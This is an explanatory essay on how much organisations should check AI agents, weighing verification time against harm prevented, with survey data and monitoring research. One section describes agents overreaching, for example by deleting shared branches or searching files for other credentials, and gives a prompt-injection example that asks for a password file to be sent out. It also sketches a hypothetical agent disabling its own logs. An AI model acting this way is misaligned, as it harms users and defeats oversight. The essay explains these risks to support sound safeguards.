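# The costs of pervasive distrust in organizations that use AI agents

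## AI agents at work and the meaning of trust

In an organization that uses AI agents, pervasive distrust means checking nearly everything the agents do, even when harm is unlikely or would be minor. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps and takes actions itself, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Checking protects an organization from errors and harmful actions, but it takes time and attention and can strain relations among coworkers. Much of the research on how much to check is older than AI agents, because psychologists and engineers have studied for decades how people come to depend on autopilots and factory controllers.

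In the second quarter of 2026, 53% of the large US firms in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) had deployed AI agents, and the share coordinating several agents across workflows had doubled in one quarter, from 9% to 18%.

A coding agent works on a company's software. A programmer might ask it, in ordinary English, to find out why the nightly billing job keeps failing and fix it. The agent reads the error logs, finds the faulty code, edits two files, runs the tests, edits one file again after a test fails, and saves the result on a new branch, a separate version of the code that colleagues can inspect before it joins the main one. To do this, it needs permission to read and change files, and often to reach the servers that hold live data. A programmer can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent that runs the wrong command on a live server may do damage before anyone has read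 its output. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, therefore asks the user by default before it runs a command or changes a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, though users can choose modes with fewer questions or none.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Management scholars usually start from the definition of trust that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995). They define trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, based on the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the trusting party, whether or not the trusting party can monitor or control the other. They had people in mind and limited the definition to parties that seem to act with a will of their own, so it fits AI agents only loosely.

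Mayer and colleagues' contrast between trust and cooperation applies well to AI agents. An employee can work smoothly with a colleague she does not trust if a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her, because she runs little risk. A programmer who approves every command before a coding agent runs it is in much the same position. She can use the agent without being vulnerable to it, but approving the commands takes up her time. Mayer and colleagues also observed that trust has to replace supervision where nobody can watch the work directly. They were writing about self-directed teams, but this applies at least as well to a company running several hundred agents at once.

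In 2004, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* extended the concept of trust to machines. It defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help the truster reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the truster has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic system and still leave it off because engaging it takes too long, and a programmer with a deadline in an hour may accept code that she has serious doubts about.

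The two definitions of trust differ slightly. In the billing job, the programmer can hold the same opinion of the agent all day, yet let it work on a test copy of the database and refuse it access to the live one, because much more is at stake there. Her willingness to depend on the agent changes even though her attitude towards it does not. Decisions about checking depend on willingness, so trust here means willingness to depend on a person or system whose behaviour one does not fully control. Reliance means acting on the output of a person or system, regardless of how one feels about it.

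Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Distrust in this sense is always a mistake, so someone who keeps an unreliable agent away from the payroll is well calibrated rather than distrustful. Lee and See also consider resolution, which is how finely trust varies with capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions. A programmer whose trust is specific would let the coding agent run tests unattended but read every command that touches a database. A programmer whose trust has poor resolution would keep the same rules after an upgrade that halved the agent's error rate.

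Few workers seem able to calibrate their trust this way. In May 2026 Sapio Research surveyed 4,200 managers and employees in ten countries for TeamViewer's *Path to the Autonomous Digital Workplace*, and 51% said they did not always know when to trust AI and when to verify it.

Poor calibration leads people to rely on automation too much or too little, which Parasuraman and Riley called misuse and disuse in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Lee and See give cases of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers, and the mills lost part of the benefit.

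Misuse causes accidents that lead to inquiries, while disuse makes a mill run a little worse than it could, which nobody investigates. This difference probably matters, because an organization that learns only from its incidents will tend to add checks and seldom remove any.

With the coding agent, misuse would be approving a change to the live database without reading it, and disuse would be having a person retype edits that the tests had already covered. Some managers suspect this kind of misuse. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Vanson Bourne survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with over $500 million in revenue, in which 45% believed that their people used AI output without checking its accuracy or suitability. The survey measured what managers believe about their staff, which may differ from what the staff do.

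### Four ways an agent can do harm

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and it keeps an internal log of incidents.

An agent may go beyond what its user asked. In one logged case, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". It listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic finds such cases hard to catch because the action looks like sensible problem-solving taken a step too far.

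An agent may also make an honest mistake, typically about how much an action will affect. It might empty a shared database, thinking it was a test copy. In one logged incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

The third danger is prompt injection. An agent reads a great deal of material that its user did not write, and an attacker can plant instructions in it. Anthropic gives the example of a file containing a request to send the project's settings file, which often holds passwords, to a web address "for validation". An agent that complied would send the attacker any passwords in the settings file.

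Finally, the agent may pursue an aim of its own, which AI researchers call misalignment. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the model screening the agent's actions, Anthropic reported that it tested every model for misalignment but had seen no case in practice. In a hypothetical case, a coding agent that had acquired the aim of staying in operation might repair the billing job as asked but also switch off the logs that record its actions. Anthropic's default rules block an agent from disabling logging or changing its own permissions, whatever the motive.

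Blocking a deletion works the same way whether the agent blundered, overreached, followed planted instructions or pursued its own aims. But the cause matters a good deal when deciding how much trust a clean record justifies. Two months of good work by the coding agent is decent evidence that it seldom blunders or overreaches on similar tasks. It is weaker evidence about planted instructions, because an attacker chooses when and where to plant them. It is weakest as evidence against the agent having its own aims, because such an agent might behave well only while doing so served them.

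Agents that pass testing before release still need checks. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported on an August 2026 survey of 140 readers and panel members of the technology outlet VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organizations test AI before deployment, 61% said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that reached customers within the past year. The respondents were self-selected, and the figure is not a failure rate per agent, so it supports some checking but does not show how much is needed.

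### What pervasive distrust can cost

Pervasive distrust is a practice that a company can follow without anyone feeling distrustful. A security department may think highly of the coding agent and still demand a signature for every edited file because a policy written two years ago requires one. Heavy checking is not always pervasive distrust. If a wrong command could wipe customers' records, reading every command that touches those records is proportionate to the possible harm. Checking goes wrong when an edit to a code comment gets the same scrutiny as one of those commands.

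Nobody has shown that an AI agent resents being checked. The costs of checking fall mainly on people, and not always on the same people. Reviewers lose time, which their employer pays for. Delay is a separate and often larger cost. A two-minute review can hold up a billing repair for a day if the reviewer is asleep or in meetings, which hurts the programmer who is waiting and the customers with wrong bills. Reviewers also look less closely after many harmless requests, and if they let a harmful one through, the people it affects suffer.

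Other costs come from how staff respond to controls. Some find workarounds. Anthropic notes that many Claude Code users set up blanket permissions for convenience, and those permissions cover the commands most capable of causing damage. Pogorelec quotes a manager at a Canadian healthcare company who admitted to uploading company information to an AI app despite understanding the security risk, and who remarked that "blocking access doesn't work". Morale can also drop, and people who feel controlled may put in less effort. Another cost is suspicion between colleagues. A reviewer told to doubt all AI-assisted work will eventually wonder which of her teammates' changes are their own, and her teammates will notice.

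These costs need different remedies. A second reviewer would shorten the delay and do nothing at all for the suspicion.

### How far companies say they trust agents

The most widely repeated figure comes from *From the Edge to the Core*, a report by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services. In July 2025 the group surveyed 603 members of the *Harvard Business Review* audience who were involved in their organization's technology decisions and whose organizations had at least considered AI agents. The sponsors were Workato, which sells automation software, and Amazon Web Services (Lichtenberg, 2025). Only 6% said their organization fully trusted agents to run core business processes from end to end, for example from choosing a supplier to paying it. Another 43% said it trusted agents with limited or routine tasks only, 39% with supervised uses or complex work outside the core, and 8% not at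 all. The remaining 4% did not know.

The survey answers can be read as less worrying than the "profound trust gap" that Workato's chief information officer described in the report. More than four in five respondents trusted agents with something, and most of them decided based on the task, as people with specific trust would. Only 9% had fully deployed agents at the time, so a company that handed over its whole purchasing process would have been relying on very little experience.

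In a newer survey, Edelman Intelligence questioned 1,100 senior business and technology leaders in eight countries for Kyndryl (2026), an IT services company, between 24 March and 30 April 2026. About a quarter said they completely trusted AI systems operating without human oversight. This does not show a rise from the earlier survey's 6%, because the questions and samples differ. Two-thirds of Kyndryl's leaders had given AI autonomous read and write access to core systems, CIO Dive reported, so many of them must be relying on systems they do not completely trust. That need not be reckless if the access comes with checks, but EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) gives reason to doubt that it usually does. Of 1,754 business and government leaders whom EY and Oxford Economics surveyed, 41% said that agents could make or approve material business decisions,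 but only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery in place across most or all of their agents.

VentureBeat asked the same question in July and August 2026, and respondents were more cautious the second time. In July, 75% of respondents at organizations with autonomous agents either let some changes go live on automated checks alone or were building towards it within a year. In August the share was 56%, while the share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. Plumb points out that the first share also fell among final purchasing decision-makers alone, from 88% to 61%. However, the two surveys drew separate groups of volunteers, and so large a change in one month may partly reflect who happened to answer.

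Nearly all these sponsors sell software or advice for putting AI to work, so a trust gap is a convenient finding for them. The results also depend on how the questions are worded. In the survey by TeamViewer, which sells remote-support software, 61% preferred AI to take no independent action, yet 54% were very or completely comfortable with AI automating simple, repetitive tasks without human input, so at least 15% must have given both answers. Respondents also reported spending an average of two hours a week checking AI-generated work.

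## Measuring what checking costs and what it prevents

The two hours a week that TeamViewer's respondents spent checking AI-generated work may or may not have been worthwhile, depending on how much time the AI saved them and what the checks caught. To find out, an organization has to measure its verification burden, which is the time and attention people spend checking work they did not do themselves and the delay this causes, and compare it with the harm the checks prevent.

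The net gain from agents is the time they save, minus the time people spend checking their work, waiting for approvals and redoing what the agents got wrong. The checks are worthwhile if the damage they prevent would have taken more hours to deal with than the checking and waiting do. Rework reduces the net gain from agents but shouldn't be counted against the checks, because someone would have to repair the agents' errors anyway, usually later and with more work.

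### Counting the hours

Checking is hard to observe because it looks like ordinary reading. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which examines how developers work with coding agents, separates a person's own checks from those they ask the agent to run. It also counts testing, trying out the application and reviewing output separately, and does not assume that time spent viewing code is checking, since people look at code for several reasons. A programmer who has the billing script open for twenty minutes may be verifying the agent's edit or trying to remember how the script works.

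A log of each item is more useful than a weekly total. *Verified, not generated* (2026), on AI-written study materials in a university course, recommends logging the verification time and changes made for each item, so that a decline in checking shows up before students see the results. Suppose a code reviewer's average falls from eight minutes per change in March to ninety seconds in June. She may have become quicker or stopped reading, and the number of corrections she makes helps show which. The paper also recommends counting checking towards workloads, so that the efficiency gain does not become unpaid work for graduate tutors on insecure contracts.

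The log should have an entry for every round of review. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found code harder to check when they had not written it. They also felt they had to reread all the code whenever the agent fixed something, since it might have changed other places too. A reviewer who does this will read the billing repair four times if it goes through three corrections.

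Approval tools usually record when a request was sent and answered, so waiting time is easy to calculate. But it overstates the loss, because people may do other work while they wait, as developers in one of the trials described below often did while an agent ran. Only the time the programmer could not use for other work should count toward the team's hours. The company should record the delay to customers' bills separately, in days.

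People checked each other's work before agents arrived. *The End of Code Review* (2026) reports that developers at large organizations spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing code. A company therefore needs a baseline from before it adopted agents, or from a team that does not use them. Otherwise it will attribute to agents the reviews it would have done anyway.

Counting the hours spent on checking leaves out the strain of it. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, a study of AI use at work, links intense oversight of AI to mental exhaustion. According to Big Medium's *When Using AI Leads to Brain Fry*, workers in the study whose agents needed a high degree of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose agents needed little. Agents that need close oversight may also be doing the hardest tasks, so oversight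 may not explain the whole difference.

### Where the work goes when people stop watching each step

A company with a heavy checking burden may let its agents run without asking permission at every step. A time sheet that tracks only approval prompts will then show a large drop in time spent checking, but Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that much of the work has moved elsewhere. Before the agent starts, someone must decide what it may touch and which actions need confirmation. While it runs, the system must keep records good enough for a person to notice trouble and step in. Afterwards, someone must validate the result and repair any unintended effects, and the company must be able to answer anyone who disputes what happened.

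With the billing job, a programmer who used to approve forty commands now approves none. But a platform engineer spends an afternoon writing access rules and revisits them every month, and an accountant compares a sample of the new bills with the old ones. If the agent has charged some customers twice, support staff take the calls and the customers lose time too. The change can still be worthwhile, because one access rule covers every later run, while approvals grow with the number of commands. The company will only know if it counts the hours of the engineer, the accountant and the support staff as well as the programmer's.

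Shi and DiFranzo also examined 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers, to see how well they cover this displaced work. Records of the agents' actions were clearly visible in 37. Only 6 made clear where a person or a policy could stop the agent, 4 showed a validator independent of the agent, 2 explained recovery, and 1 described a way for affected people to challenge an action. Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents deliberately, and companies may have unpublished controls, so the audit does not show how common such controls are. It does suggest that a company building its system from public examples will find plenty of help with logging but very little with repair.

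In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 63% of 203 developers required approval or warnings before risky actions, but only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Without those records, the other 80% would struggle to work out which checks had stopped anything.

### What people say they spend

The most striking figures on time spent checking AI output come from companies with something to sell. UnlikelyAI commissioned Censuswide to survey 1,000 business decision-makers in sectors including energy, finance and healthcare. The company's release, published by Onrec as *AI mistrust is making work slower, not faster*, reports that employees spend 2 hours 41 minutes a week using AI and 2 hours 30 minutes verifying, checking or redoing its output. Respondents estimated these times for employees across their organizations, according to Quinn's *AI Burnout Costing UK Firms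 £29 Billion A Year*. Commenting on the results, UnlikelyAI's chief executive said users could fully trust his own company's models.

Checking time should also be compared with the time AI saves rather than the time people spend using it, since an hour with an agent may replace a day's work or none. UnlikelyAI's £29 billion a year is the wage cost of all verification time in UK organizations with 250 or more employees. The figure includes checks that stop wrong payments, so some of the money it presents as lost was well spent.

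Workday (2026), which sells software for managing staff and finances, hired Hanover Research to survey 3,200 full-time employees in November 2025. They worked in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, all at organizations with at least $100 million in annual revenue. Workday calculates that for every ten hours AI saved, organizations spent nearly four correcting, clarifying and rewriting poor output. Workday's *Measuring the Real Value of AI* puts this rework at 1.5 weeks per employee per year, which implies that AI saved each employee roughly three hours a week before rework. Workday presents the rework as a hidden drain, but by its own figures, employees keep about six of every ten hours saved.

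Another vendor, the document software maker Foxit, surveyed 1,000 desk workers and 400 executives in the United States and Britain. Slashdot's *AI's Productivity Boost* reports that the executives believed AI saved them 4.6 hours a week and spent about 4 hours 20 minutes verifying its results, a net gain of 16 minutes. That subtraction is sound only if the executives estimated their savings before checking. If they had already allowed for checking time, Foxit subtracted it twice.

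Estimates like these are weak evidence even when the sponsor has no product to promote. People find it hard to estimate how long a task would have taken by another method, and even harder to do so for their colleagues. They also categorize their time differently, so one person may record as "checking" the same work that another records as "using AI".

### What happened when researchers timed the work

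Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared developers' beliefs about how much time AI saved them with measured times. Their study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, involved 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each one. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

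The researchers also labelled screen recordings at a resolution of about ten seconds. When the developers could use AI, they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. At those rates, a task that took 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it, including about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and about 5 of waiting. Checking doesn't account for the whole slowdown, because the developers also spent time writing prompts and were idle more. They knew their projects unusually well, so AI had less to add, and they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old.

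The trial is now out of date as a guide to speed. METR (2026) began a larger one in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the original group were 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited developers were 4% faster, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considers these results unreliable. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back some tasks for the same reason. The missing tasks were probably those where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is likely larger. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

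METR has since tried other methods. For *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), seven of its technical staff supplied 5,305 transcripts of their work with Claude Code, and a language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings factor on the assisted tasks ranged from about 1.5 to 13. In a separate METR survey of 349 technical workers (2026), the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast. METR warned against taking such answers literally because people in its early-2025 trial had overestimated the effect of AI on their time by 40 percentage points.

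The 2025 result still matters for the verification burden because it concerns how well people judge their own time, and better models do not obviously improve that. A company that asks its staff how long they spend checking should also time a sample of them.

Other measurements of checking vary with the task and the definition. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites an earlier study in which programmers spent 22.4% of their sessions verifying code, more than twice the share in METR's recordings. The engineering-analytics company Faros AI has records from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that individual gains persisted in those records up to May 2026, but that time spent reviewing proposed changes, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster than the gains.

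In the Faros figures, people spent longer checking while more faults got through. Teams may have taken on riskier work, and the records cannot separate that from worse code or weaker review. Still, the figures are evidence against the claim in *The End of Code Review* that human review already costs more than it is worth. The claim depends on AI reviewers catching a growing share of defects, and if they were doing so across the industry, incidents per change should be falling.

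*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people finish a first task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code. When they had to extend the work without the agent, most of the early advantage disappeared. A company that times only the first task will therefore overestimate the agent's benefit. *AI Debt* similarly argues that organizations should measure whole workflows, because saving one person an hour can create extra work for a colleague.

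### Why it is hard to know when to stop

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, explains in *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) why it is hard to set a precise time budget for checking. People writing a report generally know when it is done, or at least good enough, but people checking one don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. If they find nothing, the report may be sound or they may have stopped too early.

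She compares it with airport security, where screeners miss rare threats more often than common ones because they easily conclude that a rare threat isn't there. The same problem may arise as agents improve. When most of the billing agent's changes are fine, a reviewer who reads each one carefully finds few errors, and Feigh cites research in which people became less vigilant when automation usually performed well. Finding an error also starts another round of correction and rechecking, and people are less likely to fix an AI's mistake when the fix takes more work.

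Feigh traces the problem to the engineer David Woods, who in 1985 described a double bind in automation, in which the machine has the practical authority while a person keeps the responsibility. She thinks employers who hold workers accountable for AI-assisted output must also give them the time, training and authority to verify it. She does not claim that the research establishes a universal verification "tax", and the spread of measurements above suggests that there isn't one.

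An organization can make it easier for reviewers to stop checking by defining when a check is finished. For a billing job, that might be when the tests pass, the reviewer has read every command that touches live data, and twenty sample invoices match the old ones. Reviewers' checking times can then be compared, which isn't possible when each reviewer stops once she feels comfortable.

Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners who review coding agents' plans, and six described skimming, setting themselves a time limit or approving plans with little scrutiny. One estimated that reading a section he had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. The researchers then built a tool that lets developers question and edit particular parts of a plan. In a trial with 16 developers, participants spent longer on review than with the ordinary planning modes but felt more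 in control of what the agent would do. Whether the extra time was worth it depends on how many faulty changes it prevented, which a feeling of control does not measure.

### What happens when people check too little

In their global research, Lockey and Gillespie found that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it (*AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, 2025). In a survey for Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder, 35% of more than 1,000 employed US adults said they rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it (*More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output*, Trade and Industry Development, 2026).

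The gap between 66% and 35% may come largely from the wording. Someone who once pasted an unread summary into an email would count toward the 66% but perhaps not the 35%. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 and got a more reassuring result. About 75% of those who answered the question said they checked at least some of the time. All three results could be true of the same people if they check sometimes but not always.

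Unchecked use does not always reflect high trust either. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* compares the school's latest survey with an earlier one in 17 countries and finds that adoption of AI has risen markedly since 2022 while trust in it has declined.

Nobody needs to verify an AI's suggestions for naming a meeting room, but not checking can be expensive when the work matters. Deloitte Australia apologised for a A$440,000 report to the federal government that contained several AI-generated errors. Not checking can also save the sender time while creating more work for the recipient. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* describes a study of workslop, meaning AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to do the real work. In that study, 40% of workslop passed between peers.

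To put a figure on too little checking, a company needs to know how often the agent errs, what an error costs and how many errors a check would stop. The damage that a check prevents is

number of actions × share that are harmful × catch rate × cost of each error,

where the catch rate is the share of harmful actions put before a reviewer that the reviewer stops. Suppose an agent makes 200 changes a month, 2% of them are harmful, and each harmful change takes ten hours to repair. That is 40 hours of potential damage. A perfect reviewer would prevent all of it.

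*AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study by Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which people working alone caught only 36.7% of an AI's wrong answers on facts, bias and unsafe actions. Those tasks differ from reading code, but at that rate the reviewer in the example would prevent about 15 hours of damage a month and fail to prevent about 25. A company that assumed its reviewers caught everything would overstate the value of its checks nearly threefold.

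The share of errors that reviewers catch can also fall while checking appears to take less time. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, worry that expert reviewers will resign, leaving junior colleagues who are readier to trust AI-generated content and approve it quickly. Review hours would then drop, which would look like an improvement on the company's dashboard. Only a record of the errors that got past review would reveal the loss, so a company should log those errors as carefully as the ones reviewers catch.

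### A worked example

In a hypothetical team of ten people who all use agents, each person saves 6 hours a week but spends 2.5 hours checking the agents' work, 1 hour waiting for approvals and 0.5 hours redoing faulty output.

| | Each person, hours a week | Team, hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved by agents | 6 | 60 |
| Checking | −2.5 | −25 |
| Waiting for approval | −1 | −10 |
| Redoing work | −0.5 | −5 |
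| Net gain | 2 | 20 |

The team is better off with agents than without them, but that does not justify the checks, which take 35 hours a week in checking and waiting. Suppose the log shows that the checks stop one error a month that would have taken 40 hours to repair. That saves about 9 hours a week, so the checks take about 26 hours a week more than they save. To break even, they would have to stop nearly four such errors a month.

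The team should redesign the checks rather than drop them all. Suppose people found every error in the log by reading the commands that touch the live billing database, which takes the team 3 hours a week and prevents 9 hours of damage. The other 32 hours of checking went on edits to comments, test files and internal notes, and caught nothing. If the team kept only the database check and rework stayed the same, its net gain would rise from 20 hours a week to 52. With no checks, it would be about 46.

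Team averages hide how unevenly checking is divided. If two senior engineers do 15 of the 25 checking hours, each of them spends 7.5 hours a week checking to save 6 hours, and loses time even before waiting and rework are counted. The other eight team members each check for little more than an hour and think highly of the agents. When the senior engineers complain, the team's figures will appear to contradict them.

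The estimate is also limited by the log it relies on. Repair hours leave out the harm to customers who receive wrong bills, and a short log provides little evidence about rare disasters. If a certain kind of error happens at random, twelve weeks without one is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of one every four weeks. A single error can also do more damage than all the others in the log combined. The team's checks take 1,820 hours a year, about as much as one person works, so they would save as much time as they take if they prevented one accident a year that took that long to fix.

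## What distrust does to effort, cooperation and morale

The worked example assumed that the ten people on the team would work equally hard however closely they were checked, which may be wrong. If a colleague must read every change the coding agent makes, the programmer who asked for the change may take the rule as a judgement on her, because she chose the task, wrote the instructions and accepted the result. Economists and psychologists studied how people respond to checks long before AI agents existed, and their findings conflict. Some people steal less or work harder when observed, while others contribute less than they would have voluntarily.

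### The economic case for watching people

The standard argument for monitoring comes from agency theory, in which the "agent" is a hired person, not software. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) sets out this argument before testing it. An employer pays a worker to do certain tasks but cannot write every detail into the contract, so the worker has some freedom in how she does them. If she cares only about her pay and her own ease, she will do the least work that keeps her paid, and she can do so because her employer does not know what she is doing all day. Monitoring gives the employer some of that knowledge, so the theory predicts that monitored workers will perform better than unmonitored ones.

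*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) extends the argument to dishonesty. Its example is a restaurant server who can raise her income by selling more, which brings in more tips, or by stealing, for instance by pocketing a customer's cash and cancelling the sale. Stealing risks punishment and may make her feel guilty. If management becomes more likely to catch her, she should steal less, work harder at selling to make up the lost income, and be more inclined to quit.

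Under this theory, occasional checks can be enough to deter theft. Suppose a server could pocket $20 and would lose $3,000 if the restaurant fired her. A one-in-a-hundred chance of being fired costs her $30 on average, more than she would gain from the theft. A manager who checked one bill in a hundred and always fired thieves would deter her, provided she weighed only the money. The economist Gary Becker described this strategy of rare checks and heavy punishment in 1968, but Pierce and colleagues note that firms seldom use it.

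Agency theory also leaves out how workers interpret monitoring. As Siegel and colleagues recount, the economist Bruno Frey objected in 1993 that monitoring signals mistrust and that people may respond by working less.

### The hidden cost of control

Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested Frey's objection in an experiment, reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. They paired participants anonymously and gave the worker in each pair 120 points and the employer none. The worker decided how many points to hand over, and the employer received two points for each one. Points were worth real money.

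Before the worker decided, the employer could leave her free to give any amount or impose a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the session. Each worker stated what she would give in each case before learning which the employer had chosen. The researchers could therefore compare the same person's generosity with and without control.

A selfish worker would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so an employer who expected selfish workers would always impose the minimum. In the experiment that would have been a mistake:

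| Minimum | Average given with control | Average given without | Employer's income with control | Employer's income without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 | 24.4 | 50.2 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 | 35.0 | 46.0 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 50.8 | 53.4 |

Depending on the session, 42% to 64% of workers put in less effort when they were controlled. Most of them saw the required minimum as a sign of distrust and a restriction on their freedom. The hidden cost of control is the effort that people withdraw in response to it.

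Control raised average effort by forcing selfish workers to give something, and lowered it by making some generous workers give less. Suppose an employer has ten workers and imposes a minimum of 10. Four of them would have given nothing and now give 10 each, a gain of 40 points. The other six would have given 40 each but now give 30, a loss of 60, so total effort falls by 20 points. With seven selfish workers and three generous ones, control would have gained 70 points and lost 30. Whether control increases total effort depends on the mix of people, so an employer who assumes the worst of a mostly generous group will do badly.

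The smallest minimum did the most damage. It extracted only 5 points from a selfish worker, yet generous workers apparently read as much distrust into it as into a stricter one. If the same holds in workplaces, the worst checks are those that prevent almost nothing, such as requiring a signature to edit a code comment.

In another treatment, the rules of the experiment, rather than the employer, set the minimum of 10. Workers gave markedly more than they did when the employer had chosen the same minimum. The restriction was identical, so workers largely resented the employer's decision to restrict them. Programmers may therefore accept a second reader for every change to live data more readily when a rule requires it of everyone than when a manager requires it of one person. This extrapolates from a game played for points, but a company could easily test it.

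Later experiments cast doubt on the size of the effect. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control: four repetitions and an extension*, repeated the sessions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 students in all. Their results largely conflicted with the original ones. Workers held back somewhat under control, but usually too little to significantly reduce the gain from the minimum. The results may have differed because the student samples did.

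Both sets of experiments also involved strangers who met once, for a few minutes, and handed over money instead of doing any work. A programmer who feels distrusted by her manager could work less hard for months, but her salary, her reputation and perhaps a liking for the job may give her reasons not to, and the experiments included none of these. The hidden cost of control is best treated as a real possibility of unknown size, so it would be a mistake to subtract a fixed number of hours for it in a calculation like the one for the billing team.

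### What monitoring does at work

Siegel and colleagues combined 63 studies of what happens when employers track staff with cameras, call recordings, location sensors and software that counts keystrokes. The studies cover 70 separate samples of people. Siegel and colleagues report their results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association.

| Outcome | Average correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
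|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 | 16 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 | 34 |
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 | 32 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 | 11 |

Counterproductive behaviour includes slacking, wasting the organization's resources and humiliating colleagues.

These effects are small. If monitoring were unrelated to stress, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one 50 times out of 100. With a correlation of 0.11, that rises to about 56 times. A manager would not notice this difference in a team of ten, but it adds up across a company of 10,000.

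The performance result counts more against agency theory, because the interval makes a large average gain unlikely. Employers mostly justify monitoring by its effect on performance, but on average it seems to have made staff slightly unhappier and more stressed without improving performance.

The correlation between monitoring and stress varies widely. Siegel and colleagues estimate that its true value differs between studies with a standard deviation of 0.18. If the differences follow a bell curve, monitoring is associated with lower stress in about a quarter of settings. The correlation was zero in laboratories and 0.16 in real workplaces. Students in one of the studies put pegs in a box for five minutes, and people in that position have little reason to worry that the data will affect their careers.

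Monitoring was more strongly associated with low job satisfaction where people had performance targets (a correlation of −0.25) than where they did not (−0.08). When the monitoring system gave people feedback, monitoring had a correlation of −0.31 with satisfaction and 0.27 with stress. The stress figure means that if a monitored and an unmonitored worker were paired at random, the monitored worker would be the more stressed in about 65 of 100 pairs.

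The figure for counterproductive behaviour is the easiest to misread because it doesn't show what causes what. Workers may misbehave to get even with an employer who distrusts them, which would fit Frey's objection, or employers may install monitoring where staff already misbehave. Experiments could separate the two explanations, but only one study of this outcome took place in a laboratory. Half of all the studies date from 2009 or earlier, and many of the field studies come from call centres, where the work is far more standardized than programming.

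*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) covered 73 samples and 17,512 people. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.19, and it hardly changed with the purpose of the monitoring, what it targeted or whether it was continuous. Workers' attitudes depended more on how the monitoring was done. They felt better about it when it was less invasive and when they knew what the employer collected and why.

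Ravid and colleagues break invasiveness down into parts that an employer can change. These include how many ways the employer watches a person and whether the data identify individuals or only groups. Limiting who may see the data makes monitoring less invasive, and so does giving workers some control over when it happens. They rank monitoring of thoughts, feelings and bodily signals as the most invasive, followed by monitoring of location and then of task performance, such as typing speed.

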